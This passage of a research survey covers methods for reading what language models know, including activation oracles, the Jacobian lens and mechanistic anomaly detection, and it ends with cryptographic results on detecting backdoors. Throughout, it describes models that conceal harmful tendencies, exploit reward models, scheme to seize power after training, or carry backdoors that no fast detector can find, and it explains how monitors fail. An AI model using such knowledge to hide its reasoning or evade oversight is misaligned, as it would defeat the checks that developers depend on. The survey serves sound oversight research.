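The last two methods succeeded largely because these models had learned to keep secrets by refusing questions, not by resisting someone who starts the answer for them. Cywiński and colleagues want to know whether such methods would still work on models that are better at keeping secrets. A model might also complete "My secret is:" with something plausible but untrue. The auditors could be confident in the method only because the researchers already knew the secret.

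### Models that describe activations

An auditor still has to work out what feature descriptions and lists of words mean. Another approach is to train a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues made such models from copies of the model they wanted to study (*Activation Oracles*, 2025).

An oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholders. Inside the oracle, the researchers add an activation vector v from the other model to the activation h at each placeholder, after scaling it to the same length:

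h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds of task: answering questions about another model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that came before or after the activations. None of the activations in its training data came from models with planted secrets. The researchers then gave the oracle activations from the secret-keeping models and asked for the secret.

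On the Taboo models, the oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On the secret instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier activation-based method. Both scores are far below the 97% that Cywiński and colleagues got by letting the model write the user's next message. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and have not been trained to express uncertainty.

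An oracle can also appear to reveal more about the model under study than it does, because it may reconstruct the text that model was reading and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests this by using one model to turn activations back into text and another to answer questions from that text without seeing the activations. If this works as well as the original method, the answers reveal nothing about the model under study beyond what it had read. At least one of the usual tasks did not require any information that only the model under study had.

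To rule out this explanation, Karvonen and colleagues used a test in which the answers weren't in the text. They trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as a Maria Silva who likes pizza, then gave the models only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person's tastes. For the open-weight models, the oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for a copy that hadn't been trained as an oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle answered 35% correctly. When asked directly, the open-weight models got over 80% right. They had no reason to hide these facts, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how much the oracle missed. But the models scored nearly at chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, which suggests that the facts may not have been firmly represented in the activations.

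*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) agrees that reconstructed text makes oracles hard to evaluate, and finds faults in their standard training data. Its fixes include better example conversations and activations from several layers at once. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one model to describe the activations of several others from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families. That model is competitive with models that explain only their own activations.

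All of these methods need correct answers for training, and for the hardest questions nobody has them. Natural language autoencoders, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) credits to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, try to do without them. One model, the verbaliser, describes an activation vector h in English. Another model, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards them for making

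‖h − ĥ‖²

small, where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. A description that leaves out important information should make the vector harder to rebuild.

However, a false description can pass this test if the reconstructor has learned how to interpret it. ARC made the same objection to several entries in its 2022 contest. The training was also unstable, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), until both models were first trained on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation. The verbaliser therefore starts with a tendency to describe what the other model has read.

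*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) started training from implausible descriptions instead. After training, an automated judge rated 0.7% of this version's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the original, so having to rebuild the vector evidently didn't force the two versions to make similar claims. The paper also concludes from some of its results that the explanations came from the verbaliser's own processing rather than the other model's.

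*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a test in which a model reads English essays and identifies each writer's native language from nine possibilities. Qwen3-8B answered either from the essays themselves or from descriptions of its own activations as it read them. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. Its activations apparently contained information about the essays that it couldn't or didn't report when asked. Nobody had planted this information, so the result partly answers the worry that these methods only recover artificial secrets. Still, the researchers knew which attribute to ask about and had the correct answers to check against.

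### What a model is ready to put into words

Describing activations in English assumes that their content can be put into English. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, examines which of a model's internal representations can be put into words. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect the words the model produces now or later.

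Let h(ℓ, t) be the activation at layer ℓ when the model reads token t, and h(final, t′) the last layer's activation at the same or a later token t′. The researchers calculate how much each part of the second changes when each part of the first changes slightly. They average the result over many positions and a thousand prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then applying the network's final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output. Averaging finds what the model could output in many situations, not only what it is about to output in this one. The logit lens skips the multiplication and assumes that middle layers represent things in the same way as the last one, so it often produces nonsense in earlier layers.

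When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as it counted, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in its reward model, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model inclined to write malicious code. During some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes revealed harmful tendencies it had been concealing.

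They also found that most of what a model represents lies outside this set. When they suppressed this set, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and draw many inferences automatically, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The results suggest that a model's more deliberate reasoning uses representations it could put into words, while a great deal of its other processing doesn't.

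For ELK, a lot depends on whether the important facts are in representations that the lens can show. If a coding model plans a cheat in several steps, the plan may well pass through such representations. But a predictor that has learned to forecast camera pictures might allow for tampering automatically, as people allow for perspective without thinking about it. The lens could then miss the tampering, and even an honest model might be unable to state it. ARC's problem covers this case too, because the predictor still uses the information.

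Even a fact that appears may be hard to interpret. "Trick" could mean that the model intends to trick the user or that it suspects the user of tricking it. The lens also shows single tokens, while many important ideas take several. An extension of the lens covers some longer phrases, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts* offers another way to score longer phrases against an activation. But neither a token nor a phrase answers a question such as "Did this program pass for the intended reason?"

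### Planted secrets and ordinary knowledge

Most of these tests use knowledge that experimenters added at the end of training, which can make it unusually easy to read. Cywiński and colleagues first trained the Taboo and gender models on little besides the secret. The activations then tended to reflect the secret whatever the conversation was about, so methods that read them looked unrealistically good. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training. They warn that secrets that arise on their own, over several stages of training, may be spread more widely through the network and be harder to extract.

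Planted secrets may also make methods that read activations look better than they are, because fine-tuning puts information in the activations that is not in the input. In the framework of *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, such methods can then beat someone who reads only the transcript. When everything relevant is already in the text, a good reader might do just as well. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle could detect when models make things up, but simple prompts also worked well.

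*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies Chinese models that their developers, not the experimenters, trained to hide information. Its methods include starting the model's answer for it, training it on examples of honesty, and probing for deception. These models are a more realistic test of whether a method works on secrets that come from ordinary commercial training. They still don't test whether a method can recover knowledge that people lack, because experimenters can look up the censored information.

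Nearly all the experiments also begin with a known question. The secret-keeping auditors knew they were looking for a word, an instruction or a gender, and the researchers tuned their methods separately for each. Someone who has to check a deployed model for any possible secret has a harder task. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible secrets is real, and a method wrongly reports 5% of the others. It will raise about 50 false alarms and find at most one real secret. The same error rate might be tolerable for a single question, such as whether a program cheats.

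Karvonen and colleagues tried a more open question on models they had trained to give bad advice in one area, such as finance. They gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after this training, and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. An auditor that read the replies could usually name the area but not tell that the advice was bad. Most of these models behaved normally outside that area, so it is unclear whether a better method could have found more.

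The need to know the answer is harder to avoid. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to decide which end of their direction meant "true", Cywiński and colleagues used known secrets to tune their methods, and Karvonen and colleagues used known secrets to choose between ways of asking. Without such answers, developers would have to make these choices on easier questions and hope that they carry over to harder ones. Mallen and colleagues tested this step from easy to hard questions, but people could answer even their hard questions, such as sums with larger numbers. They add that a method can be useful without being more accurate than people or the model's own answers, as long as it makes different mistakes. A probe that is right 80% of the time could then flag cases that human reviewers would all have passed, though developers would need other evidence to settle whether the probe or the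 reviewers were right.

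## Can a deployed model be checked without asking it anything?

Anyone who questions a finished model has to choose the right question and then decide whether to believe the answer. In 2022, Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, a check that avoids both steps. Developers find out why a model normally produces a certain output, then test whether it produced a new output for the same reason. By then, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had moved almost all of its work on ELK to this approach.

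### The normal reason

Suppose the SmartVault's predictor forecasts that the cameras will show the diamond. In that forecast, millions of pixels form the right pattern, several cameras show the same object from different angles, and the object looks the same from one moment to the next. Something in the predictor's parameters must produce this regularity. In cases without tampering, the explanation might be that the predictor represents a stable arrangement of atoms and the light it reflects into the cameras. Christiano calls this explanation π.

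Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The forecast video stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The atoms did not stay where they were, so π no longer accounts for the forecast.

In more general terms, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, and E[f] its average over a trusted set. For a new input x*, the detector has to work out how much of the difference

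f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain why f varies within the trusted set.

Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, a mechanistic detector looks for unusual processing. Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023 that a factory can measure its widgets and reject any that are far from average. That ordinary method wouldn't help the vault's owner, because the forecast video looks normal. If a model adds two numbers larger than any it has seen, but uses the method it learned in training, a mechanistic detector should let the answer pass.

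Developers using this approach check only whether each output arose for the normal reason. They don't ask the model, so they don't have to train a reporter that can answer any question but might learn to simulate a human. Nobody has to understand π either, as long as a program can compare it with what the model has just computed.

Developers learn much less this way, because they can't tell from an alarm whether somebody swapped the diamond, hacked a camera or did something harmless. They can reject the plan, or shut the model down and retrain it on the case that raised the alarm. Christiano warns that this may not be enough if even a short shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or if nobody can judge the flagged case.

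ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into three steps: defining what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviour, and checking whether a new case fits one. ARC had some reason to think the definition and the check were possible. It had no simple argument that anybody could find the explanations, and considered finding them the main technical risk.

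### What must be true of the trusted set?

In the trusted set, the diamond must look safe because it is safe. The model must also make reasonable forecasts there, or it won't produce the regularity that developers want to explain. Christiano allows some exceptions in the set, because even a good predictor will give tampering a small probability. Developers only need to choose an ε larger than the share of cases in which the diamond looks safe for a bad reason.

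Suppose the diamond can look safe for N separate reasons, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. Developers don't know which reasons are bad. They call a set S of reasons "plausibly good" if it covers nearly all of the total:

(sum of pₖ for the reasons in S) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N).

For each new case, the detector finds the plausibly good set that explains the least. If that set doesn't explain why the diamond looks safe, the detector raises an alarm. With invented figures and an ε of 0.1%, it would work like this:

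| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of trusted cases | Can a plausibly good set omit it? | Result for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% | No | Passes |
| A locked door stops the robber | 9.91% | No | Passes |
| Somebody tampers with the camera | 0.05% | Yes | Alarm |
| A dog scares the robber away | 0.04% | Yes | Alarm |

The alarm about the dog is false. Christiano considers such errors manageable, because developers can try to make ε smaller, or have the AI choose plans whose reasons are about as common as in the trusted set. The method also needs a rule that lets a set omit a general mechanism, such as tampering, but not individual cases. Otherwise a set could always omit the new case, and every output would raise an alarm.

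False alarms should be rare if new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones. Xu told Filan that with a million clean examples, the rate should be around one in a million, because developers would already have seen any mechanism much more common than that. The rate would be higher if there are many rare mechanisms. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, the chance of meeting a new mechanism is the number of mechanisms seen exactly once, divided by the number of examples. If 1,000 harmless mechanisms each appeared once in a million examples, about one new case in 1,000 would raise a false alarm.

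It's also unclear how developers would know their set is clean. Xu suggested starting from an untrained model, which is too incoherent to hack every sensor, and comparing its reasons with those of a more capable version. He admitted he didn't quite know how this would work.

### Harmless surprises

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who doubts that safe distillation can work, imagines a trusted set that contains no nanobots. After deployment, a robber sends a swarm of them to carry off the diamond. The vault's AI builds its own swarm, which shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" could include this battle and still exclude tampering. He expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while others at ARC expected them only in much stranger situations. He adds that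 this disagreement may not mean much, because nobody has an actual algorithm.

Christiano raised the same problem in his original proposal. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, a clever defence is a new reason for the diamond to look safe, just as tampering is. He points out that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable. When the worry is that a model may turn against its developers, flagging everything unfamiliar for people to review may also be acceptable. But if the system rejects every new defence, someone will eventually steal the diamond.

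His main answer uses two sensors. As Xu puts it, the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but it can be in the room for any reason. He gave Filan an example with five levers that cost $1 each to pull. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth and fifth each switch on one of the two diamond sensors. A search for the cheapest plan will choose the last two levers for $2 over the wall for $3.

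Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor is on about half the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would be on in 25% of cases, but both are on in about 50%. To account for this, an explanation of the trusted cases has to include the fact that one diamond triggers both sensors. The sensors also malfunction occasionally, but so rarely at the same moment that an explanation can leave out simultaneous malfunctions and still account for 99.9% of what happens.

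To judge a new plan, the detector searches for an explanation that fits the trusted cases and accounts for each sensor separately in the new case, but not for both being on together. It finds one for the fourth and fifth levers, because each lever explains its own sensor and nothing requires the explanation to combine them. It finds none for the wall, because the wall explains why the diamond is there, and any explanation that fits the trusted cases must already link the diamond to both sensors. The detector therefore flags the levers but not the wall, although both are new.

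Filan objected that tampering can have a common cause too. If a very capable AI wants both sensors on, that desire explains why both are on. Xu replied that an explanation must include how the plan worked, which still takes a separate trick for each sensor, but he called this part of the theory confusing. Filan also asked about an AI that improves the sensors, for instance by keeping the human observers healthy and alert. Xu suggested changing the sensors slowly and collecting a new trusted set each time. Christiano had mostly put the two-sensor method aside until ARC knew more about what explanations would look like.

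### The same bad reason throughout

Christiano hoped that the detector would also catch a model that behaves well in training only because it intends to seize power later. Filan described a model that plans every day to behave until day 50 and then take over. Training ends on day 40. On day 50, the model follows the plan it has always had, so it's unclear why the detector should find anything unusual.

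Xu replied that a proper explanation of the model's good behaviour must include the fact that the check "Is it before day 50?" always came out true. On day 50 the check comes out false, so the explanation no longer applies, and the detector can raise an alarm without anyone knowing what the model is about to do.

Matolcsi is unconvinced because a scheming model always does whatever best helps it gain power, so under that description, it attacks for the same reason it used to behave. Developers could insist on a more detailed description, as Xu does, but then harmless changes would raise alarms too. Xu conceded that a detector that flags a change in anything that never varied in training might flag the year 2024, because every training example was from 2023 or earlier. Xu's reply also depends on the model having behaved perfectly in training. If it had already done small harmful things that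 nobody noticed, the trusted set would contain them, and the "normal" reason would cover them.

### When the explanation holds but the diamond is gone

A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that π explains why the predictor forecasts a diamond, not why there is one. π describes the predictor's internal workings, and the concepts used there may not quite match ours. For example, the predictor may use something like our idea that objects persist, which works in every trusted case but fails in some unusual one. In that case the diamond would be gone, even though the same internal workings would produce the same forecast and π would still hold.

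Christiano replied that the detector considers many explanations and raises an alarm if even one fits the trusted cases but fails on the new input. He was willing to assume that the predictor's concepts were as strange as the critic liked, but he still doubted that such a case was possible and asked for a concrete example. Neither could settle the matter without a precise definition of an explanation.

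Two reasons may also be different but too hard to tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number n, choose a smaller number a and check whether

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n),

which means that aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a coincidence: subtracting 1 from each of its factors gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560.

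In the analogy, a prime is a safe diamond, a Carmichael number is a case of tampering, and passing the test is a reassuring picture on the camera. Better tests can tell the two kinds of number apart. For example, 2²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, while 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, 2¹⁴⁰ would leave either 1 or 560. But people discovered such tests only in the 1970s, long after the Fermat test. Training might similarly find a predictor that forecasts the cameras well, without anyone having an efficient way to tell whether it predicts a reassuring picture because the diamond is safe or because of tampering.

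ARC knew of no pair of clearly different mechanisms that can't be told apart efficiently, but Christiano put only about a 20% chance on some precise version of the claim being both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the claim fails, a reporter won't help either, because training can't teach it a distinction that no efficient computation can make. The owner would then lose the diamond, even if one could say that the predictor doesn't know about the tampering and so ELK hasn't failed. The owner's best remaining option might be to make the sensors so secure that tampering with them is harder than protecting the diamond.

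### Deleting part of a plan

ARC also hopes to use the fragility of tampering to distinguish it from harmless surprises. As in the measurement-tampering proposal, it would delete some of a plan's actions and check whether the cameras then contradict each other. An honest AI with only half its nanobots may lose the diamond, but the cameras will still agree about whether it's there.

Matolcsi has four doubts about this, mainly that nobody knows how to delete parts of a plan in a principled way. If the AI wrote its plan in English, developers could remove half the sentences. If the plan is in a code that only AI systems understand, they could still remove parts at random, or add noise to the AI's activations and see whether signs of deception appear. Matolcsi thinks such experiments are very promising. But they don't require ARC's theory of explanations, and he suspects ARC added the fragility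 idea after its original proposal had trouble with harmless surprises.

He worries less about the number of possible deletions. If a plan needs all of its 40 actions to fool the cameras, developers need only 40 forecasts to test deleting each one. A plan with backups is harder to test, because developers have to delete an action and all its backups together before the cameras disagree.

Matolcsi's other two doubts are that the test may miss tampering by people the AI has hired, and that it flags an honest AI when a robber attacks the cameras. To catch the hired people, ARC hopes to delete parts of the explanation, such as the fact that they will reach the second camera, instead of parts of the plan. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and he has no idea whether the cameras would still agree if somebody deleted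 that fact from the explanation.

### Tests on quirky models

Researchers have tested simpler detectors that don't need a theory of explanation. These detectors record a model's activations on trusted examples, then flag new activations that look statistically unusual. The quirky models built by Mallen and colleagues are convenient test cases because they follow a faulty rule only for "Bob". EleutherAI reports that a simple detector trained on Alice's easy questions recognised Bob's hard ones with an average AUROC of 0.95.

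But that detector could do well by noticing which name was in the prompt. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made it harder to rely on names by using 16 for each character. Their trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with 12 other names for each character. This made the anomalies harder to detect on most tasks, and much harder on some.

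Their basic detector measures how far an activation vector z is from the average μ of the trusted activations:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Here Σ describes how the trusted activations vary, so a difference counts for more in a direction where they vary little. Another detector, the local outlier factor, checks whether a point is more isolated than its nearest trusted neighbours are. The researchers applied it both to activations and to estimates of how much each part of the network influenced the choice between "yes" and "no". They also counted autoencoder features that had never been active on a trusted example, trained a probe to recognise common misconceptions, and rephrased questions to see whether the answers changed.

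The average AUROCs for some of these detectors, on two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, were:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the trusted average | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Local outlier factor, on activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Local outlier factor, on estimated influence | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Number of new autoencoder features | not reported | 0.74 |
| Probe for misconceptions | 0.64 | not reported |
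| Rephrased questions | 0.51 | not reported |
| "Quantum entropy", which also uses unlabelled test examples | 0.94 | 0.79 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can miss most anomalies when its false alarm rate is kept low. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases followed two bell curves of equal width, it would catch only about 28% of anomalies at a false alarm rate of 2%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch a little over half at the same false alarm rate.

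The averages also hide large differences between tasks. This table gives the average over all detectors for each task, with the best result in brackets:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Whether a city's population exceeds a given number | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 (0.95) | no quirk learned |
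| Whether a text is positive | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | no quirk learned |

No detector worked on every task with both models. On the science questions, the answer was "true" in over 99% of the trusted examples and "false" in over 99% of the test examples, which the researchers hadn't intended. The test examples were therefore unusual whether or not the model was following Bob's rule. This is a small version of the nanobot problem, and even the best detector did poorly.

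Using several detectors together may not help much either. The distance detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor across tasks and layers, so the two tended to fail on the same tasks and layers. Detectors based on estimated influence were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining their data with the activations didn't improve the results.

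The results do support Christiano's idea in one respect. Most detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer as on questions where their answers differed, so they were responding to how the model reached its answer and not only to wrong answers. An owner who wants to know why the camera shows a diamond needs a detector that can do this.

Johnston and colleagues also propose using such detectors in training to flag suspicious training signals, which people could then investigate or discard. They tested detectors in two settings. "Online" detectors get only trusted examples and must catch an anomaly the first time it occurs, as they would have to when monitoring a deployed model. "Offline" detectors also get a batch of unlabelled test examples, which suits developers who can collect episodes and improve the detector over time. Quantum entropy, an offline method,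 had the highest average on both models. The researchers conclude that detection may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests. Neither model was trained against a detector, so the experiments don't show what would happen if the flags affected rewards.

### Backdoors

Christiano recommended testing detectors on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and can activate with a trigger. The detector gets the input containing the trigger and only has to recognise that the model is responding abnormally. He expected this to be far easier than finding a backdoor without seeing the trigger. He also suggested more natural tests, such as telling whether a character in a story gives a wrong answer because the model doesn't know the right answer or because the model thinks the character doesn't know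 it.

Detectors that read activations have a known weakness, because an attacker can make a backdoor's activations look normal. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many slightly altered copies of the model and measure how the loss on a new input changes from copy to copy, treating the original model's own output as the correct answer. If the loss on trusted examples rises and falls with it, the two probably depend on the same parts of the model. The basic score for an input x with output ŷ is the average, over all trusted examples z, of

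correlation[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where w stands for the parameters of the altered copies and ℓ is the loss. A low score raises an alarm.

On a standard set of backdoored image models, the method scored 0.93 on a measure of defence, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for several types of backdoor, including some designed to fool activation-based detectors. These results are much better than those on the quirky models, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the method would do better on quirky models.

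Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain the success by arguing that a hidden mechanism has to use parameters that can change without affecting normal behaviour, or ordinary testing would reveal it. This makes sense for a backdoor added to a working model. The argument is less convincing for the scheming model Matolcsi describes, which might plan its attack with the same abilities it uses for honest work, so that both could depend on largely the same parameters.

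*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies a more basic gap in current methods. They can show which features are active, but not which mechanisms in the parameters produce the output. Researchers have to know what counts as one mechanism before they can call a mechanism unusual.

### ARC's position in 2026

Xu told Filan in 2023 that probably none of this would work, but that if any of it did, he expected it to solve both ELK and the problem of models that turn against their developers. Three years later, an overview by one researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the organisation's plan. The researcher still thinks a working version would solve the problems of deceptive models and reward hacking, but can't describe at all how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many colleagues remain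 optimistic. But there is no precise mathematical conjecture and no serious evidence, so the idea is mostly on hold while ARC tries to understand why models perform well.

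## Does observing training make a model easier to read afterwards?

The reasons for asking during training have so far been practical, because developers have time to check an answer and can survive some mistakes. ARC's reason is different in that it may be impossible, even in principle, to work out what a finished model is doing from its parameters alone. Someone who watched training change those parameters step by step might have been able to keep a record and use it to check the finished model too.

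According to its 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) holds the stronger view that monitoring training is necessary for "adversarially robust" probes, which still work on a model that training has shaped to mislead them. The argument comes from cryptography.

### Programs that nobody can read

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but its code is useless to a reader. Programmers can easily make code confusing, but cryptographers want a guarantee. Suppose two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input. If an indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites one of them, no fast method can do noticeably better than guessing which one it was. ("Fast" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.) The rewritten code therefore hides any difference in how the two programs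 work inside.

Suppose two SmartVault predictors always forecast the same video, but only one has a variable for whether somebody tampered with the camera. After obfuscation, no fast probe could reliably find that variable, because finding it would reveal which predictor the probe was reading.

### A game about hidden triggers

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this worry through a game about backdoors. They use backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well until it notices that training is over. The functions in the game answer only 0 or 1 and belong to some class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

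1. An attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's whole code and must say which it is.

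The defender sees the suspicious input, as someone monitoring a live model would. Without that input, the task can be impossible in practice. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes how earlier work used digital signatures to plant a backdoor that no feasible examination of the model alone can detect.

Choosing the trigger at random gives the defender a chance to detect the backdoor. If two functions differ on a single input, each is a backdoored version of the other, so an attacker who could choose the trigger could call either one the original. With a random trigger, the attacker must choose the original function f before the trigger is drawn, and must then be able to plant a backdoor at whichever input is drawn.

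### Which functions can a defender protect?

With unlimited time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. It indicates how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, and for neural networks it is similar to the number of parameters. The defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is far smaller than 1/d.

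To win, the defender runs the function it received on a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from the results, and evaluates the new function on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the original answer, the defender raises an alarm. This works because a small enough sample usually contains no input that triggers the backdoor, so the new function imitates f even if the defender received f*.

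For example, let ε be one in a million and d be 100. A sample of 200,000 inputs has at most an 18% chance of including one where f and f* disagree, so most of the votes are based on samples without such an input. With enough votes, the paper's bound on the defender's chance of error is about 0.15%.

The general version of this method can take exponentially long, but it is fast for any class that has a fast learning algorithm. For some classes the defender doesn't need to learn anything. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf k steps down receives a fraction 1/2ᵏ of them.

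Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Let the trigger reach a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one. Every input that reaches the same two leaves gets the same two conflicting answers, and such inputs make up at least 1/2ᵃ⁺ᵇ of the total. The attacker may not exceed ε, so

a + b ≥ 40,

and at least one of the two leaves must be 20 or more steps down. In the original tree, a random input reaches a leaf that deep less than 0.1% of the time, since 1,000/2²⁰ is about 0.00095. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more, and will rarely be wrong.

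Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic, because it examines how the function reached its answer. Such defences can be fragile. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula that defeats a similar defence, which would look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. The formula's output differs from the original's on exactly one input, but every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. A plainer version of the same formula would expose the backdoor, so rewriting alone can hide the evidence, even without cryptography.

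| Class of functions | Time the defender has | Can the defender win? |
|---|---|---|
| Any class | Unlimited | Yes, if ε is far smaller than 1/d |
| Classes with a fast learning algorithm | Polynomial | Yes, if ε is small enough |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with all inputs equally likely | About as long as evaluating one tree | Yes, by checking the depth of the leaf |
| Circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth | Polynomial | Unknown |
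| All circuits of polynomial size | Polynomial | No, under standard cryptographic assumptions |

The last row matters most for AI, because circuits of logic gates can express essentially anything a neural network can.

### A backdoor that no fast defender can find

The attack on general circuits uses a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key K to map each input to 0 or 1. The outputs look like coin tosses to anyone without K. The attacker can "puncture" the key at one input. The punctured key still computes the correct output for every other input, but reveals nothing about the output at the punctured one.

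The original function f is an obfuscated program that contains the full key. The backdoored function f* is an obfuscated program that contains a key punctured at the trigger and a wrong answer stored for the trigger.

A third program, with the punctured key and the correct stored answer, helps show why a fast defender can't tell the programs for f and f* apart. It behaves exactly like the original, so the obfuscator makes the two indistinguishable. If the correct stored answer is then replaced with the wrong one, the defender would have to know the right answer at the trigger to notice, and without the full key that answer looks random. The defender therefore does no noticeably better than guessing. f and f* disagree on only one input, which is one in about 10³⁰ if inputs are 100 bits long.

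The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that an efficient obfuscator exists. Most cryptographers believe both assumptions, and in 2021 researchers constructed such an obfuscator based on well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

### From a secret key to a training record

A defender who had the full key could easily beat this attack by computing the right answer at the trigger and comparing it with the program's answer. ARC sees a parallel with training, where developers who worry about a deceptive model can observe the data and every step of the training process as well as the final parameters. This may be enough to detect the deception even if the finished network is obfuscated.

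The theorem doesn't establish that observing training makes a model easier to read. ARC says only that such information could "perhaps" make detection feasible, and it suggests studying a version of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computation. Training may also differ from the cryptographic attack, in which a readable key exists before the obfuscator hides it. Gradient descent might instead build an unreadable mechanism out of many small changes, each as hard to interpret as the finished mechanism.

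The 2026 overview argues more directly for observing training. Whenever the model learns something, a monitor would add it to its record. Suppose the model discovers that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but ruin the ozone layer, and humans don't know this. If the model then plans to use those chemicals, a check based on the record can still recognise the danger. The author thinks that extracting every such fact from the finished model would be completely infeasible, but that doing so during training is probably possible.

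This would avoid the problem that made ARC's attempts to get better labels fail, which was the amount of work needed to relearn what the predictor knows. The monitor would follow the model as the model learned the chemistry, so the monitor wouldn't have to rediscover it. The author accepts, "very loosely", that this amounts to training a second model that is honest by design.

Watching training can also reveal things for reasons unrelated to cryptography. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical training algorithm that tries many random sets of parameters and keeps one whose average output is unusually high. The chosen parameters may have no internal structure that explains the high average, because they were the luckiest of many. Someone who saw the search would expect a high average even without such structure, but someone who received only the parameters would find no explanation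 in them.

### How ARC would use the record

The author of the overview describes the intended process in four steps:

1. Monitor training and detect new structure as training adds it to the network.
2. Turn that structure into "advice" for a program that estimates how the network behaves.
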